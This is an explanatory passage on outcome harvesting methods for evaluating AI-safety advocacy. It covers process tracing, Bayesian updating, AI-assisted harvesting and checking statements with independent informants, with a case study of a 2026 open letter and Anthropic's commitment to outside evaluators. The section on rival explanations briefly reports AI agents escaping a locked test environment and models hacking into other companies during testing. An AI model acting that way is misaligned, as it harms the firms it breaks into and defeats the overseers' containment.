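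The other remedy is to write down at the start which changes the change agent expected, and then to record those that did not happen. Causal Map (2026), a company that makes software for evaluators, explains in its notes on a trial of automated harvesting that when nobody lists a programme's objectives beforehand, an objective without any outcomes is absent from the results instead of appearing as a zero. A group that hoped five companies would adopt its testing standard could report two adoptions as two successes, and readers would not learn about the other three.

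For each expected change, the harvester should record the social actor, the expected date, the source of the expectation, and the records and people consulted. These entries belong in a separate list because they are not outcomes. An entry such as "no adoption found by November 2026 in the company's framework or system cards" is safer than "the company rejected the standard", because the company may use the standard privately. These steps will not reveal a change that left no public trace and that nobody will discuss.

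### Language models as harvesting aids

A harvester who follows this advice will have far more to read, and language models can help. In her February 2026 webinar, Scheers suggested using them to search large numbers of documents in several languages for possible outcomes, transcribe interviews and improve the wording of drafts. They can also find potential independent informants, identify gaps in the evidence, sort finished statements and prepare summaries for different readers.

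People must still talk to the sources, review every draft and decide what counts as an outcome. Scheers says people should also question independent informants about the link between contribution and change, judge how strong the evidence is and interpret the results with the users. Capacity4dev, the European Commission's website for development professionals, reports that she demonstrated her own tools, including a chatbot called Harvest Helper. In a blog post about it, Scheers proposed that a model could ask sources the first round of questions. She is more cautious in her webinar slides, where she warns against using AI for sensitive interviews.

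In a pilot of such an interviewer, described in Causal Map's *KLAR Outcome Harvesting AI pilot (DEZIM)* (2025), 19 of 39 invited people took part, and their interviews produced 38 outcome statements. Only six met the SMART criteria, and the team kept the rest as leads to follow up. A human interviewer might not have done better on the first attempt, since statements normally need several rounds of work.

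In its 2026 trial, Causal Map used a model to draft outcomes from nineteen household interviews. The model produced 272 rows, each with a quotation that matched the transcript exactly. But some rows described services that the programme had delivered, which are not outcomes, and one change could appear twice if two people mentioned it. The model also entered the wrong source document in all 272 rows, because it received one passage at a time with nothing to identify the interview, although the software had already stored the correct source. Causal Map ran the trial on example data, not in a real evaluation, and presents it as work in progress.

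Tests elsewhere in evaluation give higher figures, though for somewhat different tasks. 3ie, which funds and reviews impact evaluations, used GPT-5 to extract information from hundreds of documents, from publication years to whether the documents described stakeholder engagement. The answers matched those of human annotators in 90 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on how complex the item was. *Classifying and benchmarking LLM-extracted summaries for policy evaluation* (Dzebo and Kappe, 2026) reports about 85 per cent agreement with human coding for summaries that a model extracted from policy evaluations. Cleaning the documents and converting them from PDF raised the average number of summaries per document from 21 to 35.

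These results don't show that a model can find most of the outcomes in a grantee's files. *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation*, a 2025 review by Nafizah, Salihu and Jibril for the UK's research funding agency, found that models summarise long documents reliably but are much less dependable at combining evidence from several. The review also describes the evidence as sparse.

For a harvest, the most useful measures are recall, the share of real outcomes that the model finds, and precision, the share of its suggestions that are real. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group considers a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.60 potentially sufficient for a first search of the literature, but asks for higher scores when the judgement matters more. If a set of files contained 100 outcomes, a model with those scores would find 75 of them and make 50 wrong suggestions. A reviewer can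 delete the wrong suggestions, but the 25 missed outcomes are a bigger problem because nobody will know to look for them.

Before relying on a model, the evaluator in the invented design could read thirty of the grantees' documents, list the outcomes in them, and count how many of those outcomes the model finds in the same documents. The evaluator should not put confidential interview notes about an AI company into a service that the company runs, and a person should check any draft that a company's model writes about that company.

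## Testing whether the work contributed to the change

An outcome statement can describe a change correctly but credit the wrong people for it. The harvester therefore needs separate evidence of the contribution and has to decide how strong a claim that evidence should support.

Suppose a parliament requires AI companies to report serious incidents, after a research group briefed the committee that drafted the bill. A claim of *sole causation* means that the briefing alone produced the requirement, which is hardly ever true of a law. A claim of *contribution* is more modest. It means that the briefing was one of the causes, perhaps because the committee's clerk copied a definition from the group's slides. A claim of *counterfactual difference* means that without the briefing the requirement would have been absent, weaker or later.

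A group can contribute to a change that would have happened anyway. If another organisation had also sent the clerk an equally good definition, the bill would have been much the same without the briefing. Even if the change did depend on the briefing, the briefing was not the only cause, because the legislators still had to vote for the bill.

### What the method requires

Wilson-Grau and Britt ask the harvester to show only that the work contributed to the change. The contribution can be direct or indirect, partial or whole, intended or not, and can range from inspiring a social actor to pressuring one. They say harvesters can establish it from validated reports, from what they see or hear directly, or from simple inferences based on either. In one of their examples of inference, an insider gives information to a journalist, and the published story leads to international pressure.

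The brief sets inconsistent standards for proving contribution. In one passage, the harvester should establish it "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard for a criminal conviction. But its SMART criteria require only a plausible link, as do Wilson-Grau's later principles. The brief also makes it optional to explain what else affected the outcome, so a statement can meet its requirements without mentioning any rival explanation.

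### The objection that it would have happened anyway

Many evaluators, especially those used to randomised trials, consider plausibility too weak as evidence that a group contributed to a change. An active group can tell a plausible story about almost any change in its field, because it will have published something or met somebody beforehand. A trial compares people who received a programme with similar people who did not. A harvester has no such comparison, and may credit a group that joined a campaign that was already winning.

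Practitioners can reply that the comparison is usually impossible. For example, nobody can rerun the European Parliament's vote on the AI Act without a particular coalition. Outcome harvesting is meant for decisions like this one, and it doesn't require proof that nothing else mattered. A detailed account of who persuaded whom, confirmed by independent informants, is also evidence of how a decision came about.

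This is a good answer to anyone who demands proof that the work alone caused the change. It is less useful to a funder who wants to know whether a grant made a difference, because an official can confirm that a meeting influenced her without knowing what she would have done otherwise. The harvester still has to investigate other causes, even without a comparison group. Contribution analysis and process tracing, two methods from outside outcome harvesting, make that investigation more systematic.

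### Contribution analysis

John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, developed contribution analysis for programmes that evaluators can't test with an experiment. His 2008 brief, *Contribution analysis*, divides the method into six steps. The evaluator sets out the cause-and-effect question, writes a theory of change with its assumptions and risks, and gathers the existing evidence. The evaluator then assembles a "contribution story", identifies its weak points, collects more evidence on them, and revises the story.

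Mayne considers a claim of contribution reasonable if it meets four conditions:

- The theory of change is plausible.
- The programme carried out the activities in it.
- Evidence confirms that the expected chain of results occurred.
- The evaluator has examined other influences, and has either ruled them out or acknowledged their part.

The conclusion depends on which condition fails. If the research group never gave its briefing, a claim based on the briefing is false. If the briefing took place but nobody can show that the clerk used it, the claim is unproven at that link, and the evaluator can look for more evidence there. If the clerk took the definition from an existing law, the briefing didn't supply it, though the group may have influenced the bill in some other way. A reasonable person could accept a claim that meets all four conditions, but the analysis doesn't measure how large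 the contribution was.

After an outcome has occurred, a harvester can write out a theory of how the change agent contributed to it, covering each step between the agent's action and the outcome. Because the harvester already knows the outcome when writing the theory, they need to test it against evidence they did not use to construct it.

### Process tracing

Political scientists use process tracing to find out how a single event, such as a war or a policy change, came about. They work out what traces each explanation should have left and then look for them. Stephen Van Evera named four tests in his *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997). The tests differ in how likely the evidence is to exist if the claim is true, and how likely it is to exist if the claim is false.

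| Test | Example from the reporting duty | If the evidence is there | If the evidence is not there |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Straw in the wind:** slightly more likely if the claim is true | The committee's chair praised the group in an interview | The claim gains a little support | The claim loses a little support |
| **Hoop:** must exist if the claim is true, but could easily exist anyway | The clerk received the briefing before the committee settled the text | The claim survives, with modest support at most | The claim is false |
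| **Smoking gun:** very unlikely to exist unless the claim is true, but need not exist | The clerk emailed a colleague to copy the definition from the group's slides | The claim is very probably true | The claim loses a little support |
| **Doubly decisive:** must exist if the claim is true, and very unlikely to exist otherwise | A complete drafting log names the group as the origin of the definition | The claim is very probably true, and explanations that contradict it are false | The claim is false |

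These verdicts are sound only if the harvester has searched properly for the evidence. If nobody has searched the clerk's emails, the group has not failed the smoking-gun test. Doubly decisive evidence is rare, because few organisations keep complete records of their reasons and fewer show them to outsiders. Strong evidence for one contribution also does not rule out others. The clerk's email would show where the definition came from, but a newspaper investigation could still be the reason the committee wanted a reporting duty.

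### A letter and a commitment

A recent decision by Anthropic shows how the tests work on a real claim. On 12 September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. Nolan (2026) reported the commitment the same day in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

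About six weeks earlier, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies had published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The claim to test is that the letter contributed to Anthropic's commitment. The exercise below uses only public records, without the interviews that a harvest would need.

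| | Letter, 28 July | Essay, 12 September |
|---|---|---|
| Main request | That the US government support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | That AI companies slow the improvement of their models, with help from governments |
| Timing | Prepare now, to have the option of slowing down later | Slow down now |
| Reasons | AI may soon automate AI research, and competition discourages anyone from slowing down alone | AI is already speeding up its own development, and a security incident in July showed the danger |
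| International action | An international effort backed by the United States | Coordination among democracies, then with authoritarian governments |
| Outside evaluators | Not mentioned | Anthropic commits to them immediately |

The two texts clearly share a subject and a phrase. Amodei used the phrase "pacing the frontier" to describe his plan and linked it to the letter's website. His proposals for coordination between companies and between governments also resemble what the employees asked for. But the letter contains nothing like his commitment to evaluators.

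Amodei signed the letter himself, which is a further complication. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the text and lists him among the signatories, along with several of Anthropic's co-founders. It also quotes a count from the day of publication that found 546 signatures from Anthropic, almost a tenth of its staff. The change agent and the social actor therefore overlap. Amodei presumably agreed with the letter before he signed it, so it can't simply have persuaded him.

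The letter could still have influenced Amodei in other ways. The signatures may have convinced him that rivals' employees would support a slowdown, or that his own staff expected him to act. Calling publicly for slower development may also have seemed less risky to him once OpenAI had endorsed the letter alongside Anthropic. A contribution analysis would need evidence that the letter influenced him in at least one of these ways. It would also need to establish who organised the letter and when they first contacted him, since he may have helped shape it.

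### The rival explanations

The July security incident is the leading rival explanation, because Amodei names it as one of his two reasons. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Anthropic also disclosed in July that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during tests, and it reported another case the week before the essay, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

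OpenAI's disclosure came a week before the letter, so it could have separately led employees to sign the letter and Amodei to write his essay. The letter and the essay would then have appeared within weeks of each other even if neither had influenced the other. The incident also explains why Amodei wants evaluators better than the letter does, since he wants them to report incidents and check safety practices.

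His other reason, that AI is beginning to speed up its own development, also predates the letter. When Anthropic endorsed the letter, it cited its own research on the subject from the previous month. By June Amodei had also published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which argued that governments were reacting too slowly to AI. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, the essay also argued for giving governments power to intervene when AI systems pose significant risks.

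Government pressure is another possible cause. Prothom Alo reports that growing numbers of US lawmakers were calling for new rules, and a company that expects regulation has a reason to propose terms it can accept. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but they signed it on 29 September, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord can't have caused an essay published seventeen days earlier, although negotiations over it might have.

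Commercial motives could have favored the commitment or weighed against it. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a slowdown could make a company less attractive to investors, while a reputation for safety could make it more attractive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices and that customers sometimes respond to them too. He presents this as a way of getting competitors to improve, but it also means that Anthropic could expect some benefit from the commitment even if no employee had written a letter.

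To explain Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, the harvester should look at what the evaluators themselves had been doing. METR, the nonprofit that Amodei names as an example in his essay, had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and in March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks testing the company's internal monitoring. On 28 July, the same day as the letter, METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate misbehaving AI agents and what access they might need. This proposal is much closer to Anthropic's commitment than anything in the letter.

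### Splitting the claim

The evidence makes more sense if the harvester splits the claim into three: that the letter supplied the phrase, that it contributed to Amodei's call for slower development, and that it contributed to the commitment on evaluators.

The claim about the phrase is well supported. The letter came first, so the claim passes the hoop test on dates. The link to the letter's website comes close to smoking-gun evidence, because Amodei would probably not have linked his words to the site unless he had the letter in mind.

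The same link is only straw-in-the-wind evidence for the claim about slower development. Amodei could have reached his view because of the incident and then borrowed a phrase that people in the industry already recognised. He names two things that convinced him, and the letter isn't one of them. This is only weak evidence against the claim, since chief executives don't always mention pressure from their staff. A smoking gun would be a message from him telling a colleague that the signatures had persuaded him to publish.

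The claim about evaluators is weak. The best argument for it is that Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. If the letter moved him towards pacing, it could therefore have led him to evaluators as well. But this depends on the unproven claim about slower development and on a further step that nobody has documented. The claim would fail a hoop test if Anthropic had already decided to embed evaluators before it knew of the letter. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company has been building a three-tier system of outside evaluators since 2025, with METR now in the top tier. A harvester should ask Anthropic when it first planned that tier, because a general programme of outside reviews could have existed for a year before anybody proposed permanent access.

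On these records, the contribution section of an outcome statement could say:

In a letter of 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Amodei used a phrase from the letter in his 12 September essay and linked to the letter's website. The letter may have encouraged him to call for slower development. Public records do not show that it contributed to Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators.

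The organisers might find this conclusion disappointing, but the harvester should revise it if they can produce a dated draft of the essay or a witness to the decision.

### Putting figures on the evidence

Some evaluators combine process tracing with Bayes' theorem, a rule for changing a probability in the light of new evidence. Barbara Befani and Gavin Stedman-Bryce describe this combination in *Process Tracing and Bayesian Updating for impact evaluation* (2017). The harvester needs three figures: the probability that the claim is true before seeing the evidence (the *prior*), the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, and its probability if the claim is false. In symbols, with C for the claim and E for the evidence:

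P(C given E) = P(C) × P(E if C) ÷ [P(C) × P(E if C) + P(not C) × P(E if not C)]

Take the claim that the letter contributed to Amodei's call for slower development, and let the evidence be his use of the letter's phrase. All the figures here are illustrative. Suppose the harvester starts at 0.5. If the letter did influence Amodei, the chance that he would use its phrase might be 0.6, since he could also have chosen his own words. If it did not, the chance might be 0.1. The calculation is then:

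0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 0.86

A critic could reasonably say that 0.1 is too low. Amodei had signed the letter, and Altman was also talking about pacing by then, so the phrase might easily have found its way into the essay anyway. If the chance of that is 0.4, the result is much less impressive:

0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60

The only change was in the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. Change agents tend to neglect this probability because they ask whether the evidence fits their story, but not how well it fits the other explanations. The shared phrase should barely change the evaluators' estimate, because Amodei would be about as likely to use it whether or not the letter influenced that commitment.

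The result also depends on the prior. Someone who starts at 0.2, because open letters seldom change company policy, would end at about 0.27 with the critic's figure. Harvesters should therefore show the result for several priors and ask people who disagree about the claim to supply the probabilities. A single figure such as 0.86 looks like a measurement, but its accuracy depends on the guesses used to calculate it.

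"The claim is false" also has to cover every way the letter could have made no contribution. It doesn't mean "the security incident was the cause", because the incident and the letter could both have contributed. A harvester who treats the two explanations as mutually exclusive will wrongly lower the probability of one whenever evidence supports the other.

### Evidence that is not independent

Harvesters usually have several pieces of evidence. They can apply the calculation to each in turn with the same figures only if the pieces are independent, meaning that once you know whether the claim is true, seeing one piece doesn't change how likely you are to see another.

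The phrase and the link in Amodei's essay are not independent evidence. Once he had decided to use the letter's phrase, he would probably have linked to its website too, whatever had made him write. If the harvester counted the link as a second piece of evidence, with a probability of 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, the estimate would jump from 0.86 to 0.97. The harvester should instead estimate how likely the link was given that he had already used the phrase. If that probability is 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false, the estimate rises only to 0.87.

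Press coverage creates the same problem. Outlook India and Prothom Alo both report that Amodei was worried about the speed of AI development and the Hugging Face incident, but both took this from his essay, so they add no evidence of his reasons. More articles based on the essay wouldn't either. A colleague who watched him make the decision could add evidence, as long as the colleague wasn't also repeating the essay. When a harvester can't estimate how closely two pieces of evidence are connected, it is safest to treat them as one.

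### When several causes were each enough

Suppose the security incident and the letter would each have been enough to lead Amodei to write his essay. He would then have written it even if only one of them had happened. If we define a cause as something without which the event would not have happened, then neither caused the essay. That can't be right, because something caused it.

In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie gives the example of a short circuit that sets a house on fire. The short circuit is a necessary part of a combination of conditions that together are enough to cause the fire, including something flammable nearby and the absence of a sprinkler. It isn't enough by itself, and it isn't strictly necessary, because a fire can start in other ways. Mayne later used this idea to explain what it means for a programme to be a contributory cause.

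The harvester still has to find out which combination of causes led to the essay. If the incident and the letter both influenced Amodei, both contributed, even if either alone would have been enough. If he had finished the essay before he heard of the letter and published it unchanged, the letter contributed nothing, however persuasive it might have been. The harvester could distinguish these cases with dated drafts, but not by asking Amodei whether he would have written the essay without the letter, because he might say yes in both.

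It is useful for a funder to learn that a grant contributed to a change that would probably have happened anyway, but this finding shouldn't automatically count against the grant. Suppose two campaigns each have an independent 60 per cent chance of persuading a company to change its policy. With both campaigns, the chance that the company changes its policy is 84 per cent. If both succeed, an evaluator looking back will find that neither was necessary. But the second campaign's funder raised the chance of success by 24 percentage points when nobody knew whether the first would work.

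### Claims that work brought a change forward

Often the strongest claim a change agent can make is that a change came sooner than it would have otherwise. METR was already reviewing Anthropic's reports and had worked inside the company, so closer access might have come eventually without the letter, but the letter could still have contributed by making it happen sooner.

The harvester first has to decide which event came sooner. Amodei announced the commitment on 12 September, and on 15 October Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. An early announcement isn't worth much if the access starts no sooner than it would have otherwise. In the week of the October update, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic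 grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Amodei seems to have made the commitment before the company had settled its terms. This would fit a decision made under pressure to move quickly, but it doesn't show who applied that pressure, and it would also fit an ordinary announcement of principle.

The number of months gained is the time between the date the change happened and the date it would otherwise have happened. The best evidence for the second date is a plan written before the change agent acted, such as a budget, a hiring schedule or a board paper. Suppose a plan Anthropic wrote in June 2026 scheduled this access for evaluators in mid-January 2027, and minutes from August showed that managers moved the date to October because of the letter. The plan would support an estimate of about three months, and the minutes would connect the gain to the letter.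 Both documents are invented, and no public record contains anything like them.

Projects can run late, so the harvester should also check how late the company's similar projects usually were. If they ran one to two months behind schedule, the gain would be four to five months. Where there is no plan, the harvester can ask several insiders when they would have expected the change, without telling any of them what the others said. Other companies' dates can help if those companies faced the same pressures without the change agent's involvement. OpenAI would be a poor comparison here, because its employees also signed the letter and Altman promised to match the evaluators only after reading Amodei's essay.

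The harvester should report the estimate of how much sooner the change happened as a range. They should report separately the possibility that it would never have happened without the work, because "three months" and "never" can't be meaningfully averaged. If the only evidence is a source's feeling that the work "sped things up", the statement can include that as the source's opinion, without a figure.

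## Checking outcome statements with independent informants

By this stage the harvester has a set of outcome statements, most of them based on what the change agent's own people wrote or said. In substantiation, the harvester checks each statement with people who know about the change but don't belong to the change agent. Wilson-Grau and Britt say that larger claims are likely to need more evidence and more checking.

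A programme that harvests only to monitor its own work doesn't have to check its outcome statements with independent informants every time. In the draft guide *Outcome Harvesting Substantiation Decision-Making Tool*, Wilson-Grau, Serpe and colleagues (2025) suggest that such a programme check its accumulated statements when it needs them for something, such as a final evaluation or fundraising, and while it can still reach the informants. Somebody sufficiently independent of the programme should lead the check. In an evaluation, they expect the check to happen as soon as the harvest is complete. The Wilson-Grau cited here is Carmen Alaíde Wilson-Grau, not Ricardo Wilson-Grau.

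### The procedure

The harvester starts by choosing which statements to check and noting what is unclear or doubtful in each. Documents can settle some of these points. *Does health intervention research have real world policy and practice impacts* describes an assessment that surveyed researchers about the effects of their work but took each study's findings from its publications, because researchers might remember selectively.

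Documents are less useful for checking a programme's contribution to an outcome. In an example from Wilson-Grau and colleagues, programme staff know how many women opened businesses in a province, but not how much of the increase came from the combined effect of their own work and a similar project run by another organisation. To find out, they could ask the chamber of commerce and the other organisation.

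The harvester then looks for informants. Wilson-Grau and colleagues advise contacting two or three for each statement, since only one or two may reply. One informant can check several statements. The World Bank has published templates, including a sample email to informants and a table for tracking their responses. The table should also list informants who never answered.

Each informant should receive the exact text of the finished statement, because someone who agrees with a summary such as "the campaign helped to free her" hasn't confirmed any of the details. Wilson-Grau and Britt illustrate this step with their statement about M.B., an Iranian human rights defender released on bail. The authorities had detained her after she took part in a United Nations meeting in New York on the status of women.

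The change agent was the Association for Women's Rights in Development (AWID). According to the statement, AWID brought together the groups working for her release, organised their conference calls, made sure they shared information, and helped them to act jointly and contact UN agencies directly. The form for the informant has two questions:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| How far do you agree with the description of the Iranian government's decision to free M.B.? | Fully agree, partially agree or disagree, with room for comments |
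| How far do you agree with the description of how AWID influenced that decision? | Fully agree, partially agree or disagree, with room for comments |

The harvester records the answers separately, because an informant may know that M.B. is free but know nothing about AWID. The form would be better with a fourth option, "I don't know". Without it, an unsure informant may tick "partially agree" and appear to have confirmed something. The form also refers only to "the government", so even full agreement wouldn't settle which body released M.B.

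When an informant doesn't fully agree with an outcome statement, the harvester reads the comments before deciding what to do. If the informant thinks the text is incomplete, the harvester can add to it. If the informant says that a fact is wrong, and the fact is essential but nobody can support it, the harvester should drop the statement. Informants may also disagree about why something happened. Wilson-Grau and Britt tell harvesters to report and compare such differences rather than negotiate a version that everyone can accept.

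Wilson-Grau and colleagues allow sources to revise a statement after the check when the team wants to learn how a change came about, but not when the harvester has to judge the programme's claims. They also want teams to decide in advance what to do if a source stands by a statement that an informant has rejected, or if two informants contradict each other. If the harvester allows revisions, the report should also include the informants' answers to the original statements. Otherwise a funder could read that informants agreed with every statement without knowing that they had rejected a third of the original versions.

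### Why informants know more about the change than about its cause

A relative or lawyer of M.B. could confirm the date of her release and the terms of her bail, and anyone who joined AWID's conference calls could confirm that they took place. But these informants might not know why Iranian officials let her go. An informant who ticks "fully agree" for the second question may mean only that AWID did the work described. The officials who made the decision know more, but they may refuse to talk, or may give a self-serving reason.

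People closely involved in a change can also misjudge its causes. Waddington, Umezawa and White (2025), in *What Can We Learn From Qualitative Impact Evaluations*, reviewed 36 evaluations of advocacy programmes funded by the Dutch government. They warn that people tend to credit individuals and projects for a change and overlook wider social forces. People also overestimate their own or their organisation's role, and may tell interviewers what they think the interviewers want to hear.

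Interviewers can make this worse. In many of the interview guides in the review, questions about the programme came before questions about results and their causes. By the time interviewees are asked what caused a result, they have been thinking about the programme for some time, and it is the obvious answer. Waddington and colleagues recommend leaving the programme out of at least the early questions. In one of the evaluations, neither the interviewers nor the interviewees knew who the client was.

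This advice is hard to combine with sending the exact statement, which names the change agent, but the harvester can do both by splitting the interview in two. An official would first explain in her own words what changed and why, and only then see the statement. If she gives three reasons and then fully agrees with a statement that contains a fourth, the harvester should report both answers and ask her about the difference.

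### Choosing which statements to check

A harvester with few statements can check them all. With more, the choice affects what the result means.

| Statements checked | What the result is good for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| All | Judging every claim in the harvest | With limited time, each check may be superficial |
| A random sample | Estimating how reliable the whole harvest is | The sample may leave out the claim that matters most |
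| The most important | Testing the claims on which a decision depends | Readers may assume that the minor claims are equally sound |
| The most doubtful | Finding and correcting errors | The harvest as a whole will look less reliable than it is |

Wilson-Grau and colleagues suggest checking either all the outcome statements or a targeted sample. They would target the statements that somebody doubts or disputes when a donor needs the evaluation report for accountability. Only a random sample, however, can be used to estimate the accuracy of the statements nobody checked.

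The evaluator in the invented design could combine the two by checking every statement on which the board's decision depends and a random sample of the rest, and reporting the results separately. The sources should know beforehand that any statement might be checked, but not which ones will be.

Confidentiality can also distort the selection of statements to check. If the evaluator leaves out statements about sensitive dealings with AI companies, the agreement rate applies only to the less sensitive ones. The evaluator should report how many statements were left out for this reason.

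### Choosing the informants

The change agent usually knows who took part in a decision, so it is the easiest source of names, but it is likely to suggest people who think well of it. A harvest in Cambodia, one of three real cases in the guide by Wilson-Grau and colleagues, limited this problem by having each partner organisation name two or three people for its statements and picking one at random to check them. The partners couldn't choose the single friendliest person, but they had still suggested everybody on the list. The informants were also people the programme was meant to help. Wilson-Grau and colleagues allow this but warn about the difference in power, since somebody who depends on a programme may hesitate to criticise it.

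Wilson-Grau and Britt also let funders or allies of the change agent choose the informants. A funder may know people whom the change agent would never suggest, but it has a stake in its grants looking successful. Informants who hope for a grant of their own may be reluctant to tell the funder that it wasted its money. A panel of outside experts is another possibility, especially for a group of related statements. The experts can judge whether the claims are plausible but may not have seen any of the events.

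A harvester who finds the informants herself avoids some of these interests, but may pick people who know too little. She can reduce that risk with a stakeholder map, a list of everyone who took part in a decision or had an interest in it, including opponents. Waddington and colleagues found such maps in only three of the evaluations they reviewed. In practice, she can take some names from the change agent and some from the map. If the change agent's suggested informants agree with the outcome statement far more often than the others, the harvester should find out why before combining their answers.

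### How published harvests did it

The published record is better on procedures than on results.

| Harvest | Statements checked | Who chose the informants | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth advocacy in Ethiopia | 14 priority outcomes, with 30 interviews | The evaluators, using workshops and a plan made with programme partners | All 14 fully confirmed |
| Programme in Cambodia | All 17 | Partners named two or three people, with one then picked at random | None given |
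| Support for a ministry in Zambia | Six, from a harvest of fewer than ten | Participants supplied the contacts | None given |
| Dutch-funded advocacy in several countries | A targeted sample from 1,700 | External evaluators | None given |

The Ethiopian harvest is the only one in the table with an agreement rate. In *Empowering Youth Through Evidence*, Ayele, Birhan and colleagues (2025) evaluated a programme that trained young people to campaign on sexual and reproductive health and against practices such as child marriage. The programme logged outcomes from the start. At a workshop halfway through, staff and other participants selected 14 outcomes, partly because there was already evidence that the programme had contributed significantly to them. The evaluators then checked these outcomes in 30 interviews, 25 in the Amhara region and five in Afar.

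The perfect score therefore covers only the programme's best-supported claims, and the other outcomes in the log might have scored lower. Ayele and colleagues give the number of interviews but not how many people they approached, and they don't report agreement on the programme's contribution separately. Most of these researchers worked for Amref Health Africa, one of the organisations whose advocacy skills the evaluation assessed.

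One of the confirmed outcomes also shows the limits of confirmation. According to the outcome statement, a youth club in the town of Shewa Robit persuaded local officials to bring back a health service for young people after its premises had been put to other uses. Health officials confirmed that the change followed sustained lobbying by the club. That sequence is consistent with the club's influence, but the local officials could have had other reasons for restoring the service.

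The Dutch-funded programme had too many statements to check all of them, so the evaluators concentrated on those where the programme claimed a large contribution to a highly significant outcome. They rated the evidence for the change and for the contribution separately, and gave an opinion on whether the contribution had been necessary and whether it had been sufficient. This approach is the best at establishing what caused a change, because it doesn't treat an informant's agreement as conclusive.

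*Evaluating the Effects of Capacity Building Initiatives and Primary Care Networks*, a harvest of changes in Singapore's care for chronic disease, checked its outcomes much less independently. The principal investigator had to do the checking, although ideally the evaluators would have paid an outside consultant. They did not consider this a major limitation, because two experts in primary care could verify most of the outcomes. But these experts were also the harvest's key informants, so if they had also supplied the outcomes, they were in effect confirming their own accounts.

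Waddington and colleagues found the same weakness on a larger scale: few evaluators clearly showed that they had consulted relevant people outside the programme. Outcome harvesting was the most common method in their review. On average, the evaluations scored above 70 per cent for combining different sources of information but below 30 per cent for protecting against bias. The programme's contribution was unclear for 69 per cent of the outcomes in one group of programmes and 82 per cent in the other. The scores depend partly on reporting, so some evaluators may have done more than they wrote down.

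### What an agreement rate can tell the users

Suppose the invented funder's harvest produces 60 statements. The evaluator draws 20 at random and contacts one informant about each. Sixteen reply, and 14 of them fully agree with the description of the change. The agreement rate among the replies is 14 ÷ 16, or 88 per cent.

Four people did not answer. If all four would have disagreed, the rate for the sample would be 14 ÷ 20, or 70 per cent. If all four would have fully agreed, it would be 18 ÷ 20, or 90 per cent. Busy people often ignore such requests, but some may stay silent because they don't want to contradict a colleague on the record. The evaluator should therefore report the whole range.

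There is also the luck of the draw, since a different 20 statements might have done better or worse. Statisticians express this uncertainty as an interval. A suitable one for small samples is the Wilson interval, which has no connection with Wilson-Grau. If *p* is the share of replies that agree and *n* is the number of replies, the interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

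For a 95 per cent interval, *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.875 and *n* = 16, this gives (0.995 ± 0.202) ÷ 1.240, or roughly 64 to 97 per cent. The simpler formula in many textbooks gives an impossible upper limit of about 104 per cent.

The Wilson formula assumes that the sample is only a small part of the whole. Here the replies cover more than a quarter of the 60 statements, and correcting for this narrows the interval to about 68 to 96 per cent. Neither interval accounts for the four people who didn't reply. If the evaluator applies the uncorrected formula to all 20 statements, the interval is 48 to 85 per cent if all four would have disagreed, and 70 to 97 per cent if all four would have agreed. A board that reads only "88 per cent of outcomes confirmed" will think the evidence is much firmer than it is.

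Agreement on the contribution should be calculated separately. If only nine of the 16 fully agree that the grantee contributed as described, the rate is 56 per cent, with an interval of about 33 to 77 per cent. This figure matters more to a board deciding whether to renew a grant.

Contacting more informants about each statement improves each check but doesn't enlarge the sample, so 40 replies about 20 statements are still a sample of 20. The evaluator needs a rule for combining the replies, for example that a statement counts as confirmed only if everyone who replied fully agrees. The formula assumes that every answer is accurate, so it can't correct for informants who are friends of the change agent. It also doesn't apply to a targeted sample such as the one in Ethiopia.

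### Independence in a small field

Independent informants can be hard to find in AI safety. A harvester who wanted to know whether the open letter on pacing AI development had influenced Anthropic might ask someone who works there, but almost a tenth of the staff had signed the letter by the day it was published. Signatories belong to the group whose influence is in question. The harvester should check the list of signatories for each informant's name before the interview, and ask those who aren't on it whether they helped to organise the letter.

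Job changes can hide similar connections. A researcher might test a company's model for a nonprofit, join the company the following year and later advise a funder on grants. She would then appear independent of the nonprofit, but she would be confirming the influence of her own earlier work. The harvester should ask where each informant worked at the time of the contribution, the outcome and the interview.

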